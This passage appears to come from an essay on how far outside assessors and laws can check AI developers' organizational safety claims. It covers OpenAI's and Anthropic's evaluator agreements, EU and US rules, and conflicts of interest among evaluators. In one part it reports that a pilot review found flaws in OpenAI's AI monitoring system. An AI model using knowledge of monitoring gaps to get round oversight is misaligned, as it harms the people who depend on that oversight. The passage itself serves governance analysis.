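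By that standard the November agreements fall well short. According to Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams, and that OpenAI itself described METR's scope as "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. (The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, as it discloses.)

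OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors may ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The terms have improved since a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, whom OpenAI accompanied on site. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the public summary and that the evaluators couldn't independently disclose those redactions. The evaluators also hadn't verified that OpenAI had fixed what they found. Apollo can now at least explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

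The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators after the Hugging Face break-in. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva, says that he and Mikita Balesni believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes the researchers' account. Whoever is right, an assessor who interviews OpenAI staff this winter should not be reassured if they raise no concerns.

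The four agreements provide useful outside evidence about the models, but a safety case author couldn't yet cite any of them to support a claim about stop authority or staffing.

### Anthropic and METR

Dario Amodei made the original pledge on 12 September and said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But on 5 October, early in the negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publications, according to two people cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

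Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the team has six people, who get company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish on risks, incidents and the company's practices. Anthropic can't veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

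The terms for staff differ sharply from OpenAI's. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may share information with METR as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. The exception for privileged information could matter for organizational claims, because executives may well have a lawyer present when they argue over whether to overrule a safety objection.

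METR has the access it would need to check much of what a safety case assumes about Anthropic, including whether people follow the company's stated procedures. No other evaluator has this access. Anthropic puts evaluators into three tiers and decides who moves up. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

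The team of six is also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the consultancy Suzu Labs thinks it will spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents while also designing its own evaluations. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but Krell objects that big banks get whole teams of examiners who rotate and have decades of practice. One might add that bank examiners work for a regulator, and the bank can't ask them to leave.

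### What the law reaches

OpenAI and Anthropic could both end these arrangements. A legal duty would be harder to drop, but some laws cover a developer's organization and others cover only its documents.

| Rule | Status | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Organizational conditions, to the extent that the audit standard covers them |
| California's 2026 laws on AI auditors | Adopted in 2026 | The auditors directly, and the developer's organization only through their audits |
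| EU AI Act enforcement powers | In force since August 2026 | Documents, information and the model itself |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | Organizational controls, with no announced way of checking them |

In Illinois, what an audit can check will depend on the standard auditors use. If they measure a company against its own safety framework, they can check organizational conditions only where the framework describes them, and the published grades suggest that most frameworks describe very little. For example, a company that never promised to keep its alert post staffed can't fail an audit for leaving it empty. Auditors could instead use an outside standard, such as the one proposed by AVERI, an institute that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes this standard,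 which has four "AI Assurance Levels".

Rules about auditors, such as California's, can help a reader decide whether to trust an audit. But even a well-qualified auditor who sees only an organization's policies won't learn whether the organization follows them.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August it has been able to require documents and information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, including through their source code, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Misleading answers can also lead to a fine, so a provider takes a legal risk if it gives the Commission a false staffing record. But the Act's articles on these models don't expressly provide for staff interviews or office visits, so the Commission could obtain Larkmoor's rota but would have more trouble finding out that two people on it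 are on loan to the sales team.

On paper, the White House Accord goes furthest into how companies are run. Six companies agreed to have internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor or evaluator. OpenAI says its November agreements support this commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But nobody can enforce the accord, and the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) notes that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies.

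Lawsuits may give outsiders more access than any of these rules. In November California sued OpenAI over what its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called an "internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, citing 80 incidents. A court may reject these allegations, but if the case goes ahead, the state can seek internal emails and question employees under oath. Because this would happen after the harm, it is a poor substitute for an assessor who could have asked the same questions before a release.

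### Who checks the assessor

A safety case that cites an outside assessor adds the organizational premise that the assessor was able to do the job. Its author can ask about the assessor's time, authority, staffing and escalation path, as she did about the developer's.

The US government's testing centre, CAISSI, part of the Commerce Department, would struggle with these questions. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. A new director took over in April but left within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since then, while keeping his own job. Under Larkmoor's rules for its own staff, a post filled this way would count as vacant. Former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and the centre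 has stopped publishing its research.

Critics worry that politicians could now mute the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president might bring it money and attention. Hatheway had already argued in May that the centre was not independent of the companies it tests. It works through voluntary agreements and presented itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. These concerns give readers another reason to ask for details before relying on a government review, though they don't show that the centre's tests are poor.

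METR has more staff continuity, but it has been short of time. When it investigated the Hugging Face break-in with Greenblatt, the team had two days on site at first, and six in total after further visits. The researchers had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. METR also acknowledged in its industry-wide risk report that any participating company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its nonpublic information, and that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

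METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which companies meter use of their models. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that evaluators depend on the industry less directly, through donors with AI fortunes and people who move between the evaluators and the companies. His follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), examines AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluation, and finds that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

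He illustrates this with an invented evaluator who assesses his sister's company while she offers him a job there at four times his salary. The example shows what the standard would permit, not that any real evaluator has softened a report. But he also points out that an evaluator who wants access to the next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently, and this applies to nearly everyone in the field. Goodfire is in a similarly awkward position, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion before agreeing to let it in as an assessor. Goodfire is said to have turned the offer down, which counts in its favour.

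Other critics suspect the opposite bias. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people fear an AI catastrophe. An evaluator whose donors expect disaster might be too quick to find signs of it. These pressures may partly cancel out, but it would be unwise to rely on that. It seems better to have several assessors with different funders and let them disagree in public. In its letter, the forum asks for this and for funding that continues when an assessor's findings are unflattering.

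Larkmoor can write some of these conditions into its contract. Its board appoints an assessor for three years and sets aside her whole fee at the start, so nobody can cut it after a bad report. She chooses which records to open. Any employee may talk to her without telling Larkmoor, and she can take a finding straight to the chair of the board. She and her team can't work for Larkmoor for two years after they finish. The register lists her terms as a separate entry, under which every claim that relies on her report expires if her team falls below three people, if Larkmoor refuses her a record, or if she starts discussing a job with the company.
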